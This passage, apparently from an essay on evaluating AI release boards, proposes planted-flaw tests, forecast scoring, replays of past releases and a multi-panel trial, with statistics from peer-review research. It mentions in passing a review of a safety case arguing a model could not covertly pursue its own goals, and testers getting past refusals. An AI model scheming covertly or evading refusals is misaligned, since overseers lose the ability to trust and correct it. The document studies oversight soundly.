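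Comparing the flaws that panels find gives results much sooner, because one file may contain dozens. It also helps a laboratory estimate how many flaws were missed, which it can't do with a single panel. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose that one panel finds 10 real flaws, the other finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second panel found 4 of the first panel's 10, or 40 per cent. If it found the same share of all the flaws, there were 8/0.4 = 20, of which the two panels together found 14 and missed 6. This estimate will be too low if the panels tend to overlook the same flaws, because their lists will then overlap more.

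If the company runs this test on a real release, it must decide in advance which verdict counts. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee did, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. If either panel objects to releasing a dangerous model, it would be safer to hold the release until the two have compared their reasons.

### Planting flaws

To test the board, someone outside it plants flaws in a review file and keeps a list of them. This person might delete the number of attempts behind a test score, replace a result with one from an older version of the model, or describe a monitor as effective when engineers tested it only on the attacks they had used to build it. Board members read the file alone and write down their objections, then discuss it and write a joint report. The laboratory can then count how many flaws each member found, how many the joint report included, and how many a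 member noticed but the report left out.

Medical journals have used this method for decades, with poor results. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers papers that each contained nine major planted errors. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58. *The Peer Review Process* reports an earlier study where no reviewer found more than five of eight. Training made little difference in the *BMJ* trial. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 errors on average and untrained ones 2.7, and rates the certainty of this evidence as low. A company with a weak board may therefore gain more from choosing different members than from giving the current ones a short course.

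A laboratory can also use planted flaws to measure what each reviewer adds to the others. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. A commercial tool called Refine.ink caught only 57, but it added more to the best system's total than any other system did. A laboratory could score a candidate for its board by counting the flaws the candidate finds that the existing members miss.

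All seven errors that escaped every system were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. A test that included only false statements would not reveal this weakness in the systems or in a release board, which often has to notice that the presenting team never ran a particular evaluation.

Flaws that test a board well are hard to write. Litvak had to make the errors subtler because AI systems caught the first batch too easily. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts weaknesses from real safety arguments into seven broad categories, which could help a company avoid planting the same kind of mistake repeatedly. AI models could write first drafts of the flaws. For *FLAWS* (2025), researchers used two models to insert errors that invalidated papers' central claims, then filtered out trivial changes, which left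 713 examples.

The number of flaws determines how small a difference the test can detect. Suppose one mix of members finds 60 per cent of flaws and another finds 80 per cent. The company wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference (the test's power), and accepts a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of flaws each mix must read is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78

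Comparing two mixes of board members takes about 80 flaws for each mix, for example ten in each of eight files, and both mixes can read the same files. Telling a mix that catches 70 per cent of flaws from one that catches 80 per cent would take about 290 flaws for each.

This formula treats each flaw as an independent trial, but a panel that is tired or confused by one file will miss several flaws in it. If each file contains ten flaws and the results within a file have a correlation of 0.1, each mix needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many flaws, or about 150.

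The company also has to count false alarms, because a member who objects to every page will find every planted flaw. Litvak did not measure false alarms. A file normally contains some real flaws that nobody planted, so independent referees would have to judge each objection that does not match a planted flaw, without knowing who raised it.

### Scoring members' forecasts

Members can also record probabilities for events the company can later check. Before a release, each member might estimate the chance that outside testers will get past the model's refusals within 30 days, or that staff will take more than an hour to act on a simulated alert.

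The Brier score is a common way to mark such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over all the forecasts. A member who gives a successful attack an 80 per cent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

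Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a member gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes an event has a 70 per cent chance and reports 70, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she reports 90 instead, it is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

Scoring members' forecasts is almost useless for catastrophes. If an event has a 1 per cent chance of happening, a member who says so expects a Brier score of 0.0099, and a member who says it is impossible expects 0.0100, where lower is better. No laboratory will have enough forecasts to tell the two members apart. It should therefore score questions that could plausibly go either way and will be settled within months, and treat the results as evidence about a member's judgement on those questions only. It should also leave out events that a member can influence, such as whether her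 own team will meet a deadline.

The statistician Roger Cooke developed a way to weight experts' judgements by their forecasting skill. Experts first answer "seed" questions to which the organiser knows the answers and they do not, giving a best estimate and a range for each. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) explains that the method scores experts on calibration and informativeness. Calibration measures whether the truth falls inside an expert's ranges as often as the expert claims, so about 18 out of twenty 90 per cent ranges should contain the answer. Informativeness is higher for narrower ranges, since an expert could easily capture the truth by making every range very wide. An expert's weight is calibration multiplied by informativeness, and *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) notes that poor performers get a weight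 of zero.

Cooke's method did very well in its best-known test, but the test favoured it. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Cooke and a colleague compared the method in 45 cases with weighting all experts equally and with relying only on the best expert. It beat equal weighting in 44 cases and came first of the three in 27. However, they scored the results on the same seed questions, and with the same formula, that they had used to set the weights, so the test doesn't show how well the method would do on new questions.

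A board would also struggle to find enough seed questions. Critics cited in the 2020 comparison argue that ten are too few and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. In an experiment with AI models in place of human experts, *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that Cooke's weights helped most when some models were unreliable. Simple averages were competitive when all the models were strong. A company could therefore give members equal votes and use their answers to the seed questions to identify anyone who is badly overconfident.

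### Replaying old releases

A laboratory can test a panel with a replay, in which the panel reviews the file for a past release as it stood on the day of the decision, without knowing what happened next. The laboratory needs the original file and panel members who took no part in the release. It removes names and dates from the file, asks the panel for a verdict and any conditions, and compares these with later events. It should draw the files at random from all releases in a given period to avoid picking only famous failures.

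Members may still recognise a well-known case, as almost anyone in the industry would with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Minor updates and models for internal use make better cases. So do old test results whose faults were found later, such as SWE-bench Verified scores from before OpenAI's audit, because the company can check members' answers against the known faults.

Replays of past decisions can mislead even if nobody recognises the file. A good outcome may have been luck, and refused releases have no outcome to compare. Today's members also know about attacks that nobody had thought of when the company made the decision, which makes them look wiser than the original board. Comparing two present-day panels is therefore fairer than comparing either with the original board.

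A thorough replay takes a lot of reviewers' time. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or four person-months in all. They read the document separately before discussing it, to avoid groupthink, and found substantial gaps. One was the assumption that an AI would need great stealth to cause severe harm, although in 2024 a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth.

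### A trial that fits in a year

A large laboratory could combine planted flaws, forecasts and replays in one experiment. Medical journals have already tested the make-up of review teams experimentally. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* covers randomised trials of changes to reviewing, including adding a statistician.

The trial would vary the number of members with recent hands-on experience and the presence of outsiders. It would use 16 panels of five people, four panels for each mix:

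| Mix | Recent hands-on experience | Outsiders | Other company staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 0 |

If each person served on two panels, the company would need 16 staff with hands-on experience, 16 other staff and 8 outsiders. It would randomly assign the people in each group to panels. Otherwise, managers might put their best engineers on the panels they hoped would win.

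Each panel would review two altered files, with ten planted flaws in each, and one past release. The company would prepare eight altered files and four past releases, so that every mix covered all of them and nobody saw the same file twice. At a day per file, the reviews would take 240 person-days, or six days for each participant. Preparing the files might take three months, the reviews six, and the analysis another three.

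Everything else should stay the same, so every panel would get the same file, time, tools and authority, for instance the power to hold a release by majority vote. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that trained junior reviewers with a checklist tool were more accurate than journals' usual process, so giving a checklist to only some panels could hide the effect of their members' experience.

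The main measure would be the share of planted flaws in the panel's final report, with the serious ones counted separately. The company would also record:

- what each member found before the discussion
- how many objections the referees judged to be mistaken
- the verdict on each file and any conditions
- members' probabilities for events whose outcome the company already knows from the past releases.

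To measure the effect of hands-on experience, the company would compare mixes A and B with mixes C and D. Each pair would have 160 chances to find a planted flaw, equivalent to about 84 independent chances if the correlation within a file is 0.1. That is enough to distinguish a detection rate of 60 per cent from one of 80 per cent. The company could regroup the same panels to measure the effect of outsiders. But if it observed a gap of only 10 percentage points, the margin of error would be about 14 points either way. The 48 verdicts would also be too few to show which mix makes more false approvals.

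Several laboratories could solve this by running the same trial. If five took part and the effect was similar in each, their combined results could reveal a difference of about 9 points. They would not need to share secrets, since an outside organisation could write files about an invented model and send every laboratory the same set. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes a medical trial at several centres that used standard papers, each containing ten deliberate errors. The organisers should calculate the difference between mixes within each laboratory before combining the results, so that a laboratory with unusually good staff doesn't distort the comparison. They should also publish their plan beforehand and the results whatever they are.

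### Time, test behaviour and commercial pressure

Those 240 days are only a little more than one person's working year. Engineers may still object that they could spend them looking for real flaws, which is a reasonable complaint if the company learns nothing from the trial. Planted flaws may also help people find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter that appeared on only 10 per cent of screens. Students found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in extra screens with known targets and told them afterwards what they had missed. The benefit depended on the planted targets closely resembling the real ones, and finding a letter is much simpler than judging a safety case, so the study is only weak support for testing a board this way.

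Members may also try harder, or look for tricks, when they know they are being tested. Airports face this problem because many countries require them to insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images and judged that 34 per cent looked artificial in some way or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Staff who learn to recognise fakes could score well without being good at finding weapons.

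Test scores can still reflect how well people do their real work. The UK requires everyone who reads breast-screening X-rays to take part in a scheme that offers sets of 60 test cases twice a year, according to Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*. Chen and other colleagues studied 447 readers and reported in *British Society of Breast Radiology* that those who did well in real screening, both at detecting cancers and at avoiding false alarms, had higher test scores than those who did badly at both.

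An AI company could reduce the problem by telling members that some files contain planted flaws without saying which. Extra effort would then probably raise the score of every mix of members, so it would matter less to the comparison. The company could also plant a few flaws in the file for a real release. This is riskier, because a false statement might affect the decision and remain in the official record unless somebody outside the board revealed the flaws before the vote.

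Commercial pressure is harder to reproduce, because delaying an imaginary model has no effect on bonuses or customers. The trial therefore tests members' ability to find a flaw better than their willingness to insist on it against an impatient chief executive. Thiokol's engineers recognized the danger before the Challenger launch, so they would have passed a test of finding flaws. Company staff have more to lose from a delay than outsiders do, so a trial without pressure probably also underestimates the value of having outsiders on the board.

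The company could add pressure by giving half the panels a memo with a launch date and news of a rival's release, then checking whether those panels approve more often than the others. It could learn more from real releases by having members privately record a provisional verdict before each meeting. If staff often switched from holding a release to approving it during the meeting, while outsiders rarely changed their minds, an independent person should find out why. The staff may have heard a good argument, but they may also have noticed what their managers wanted.
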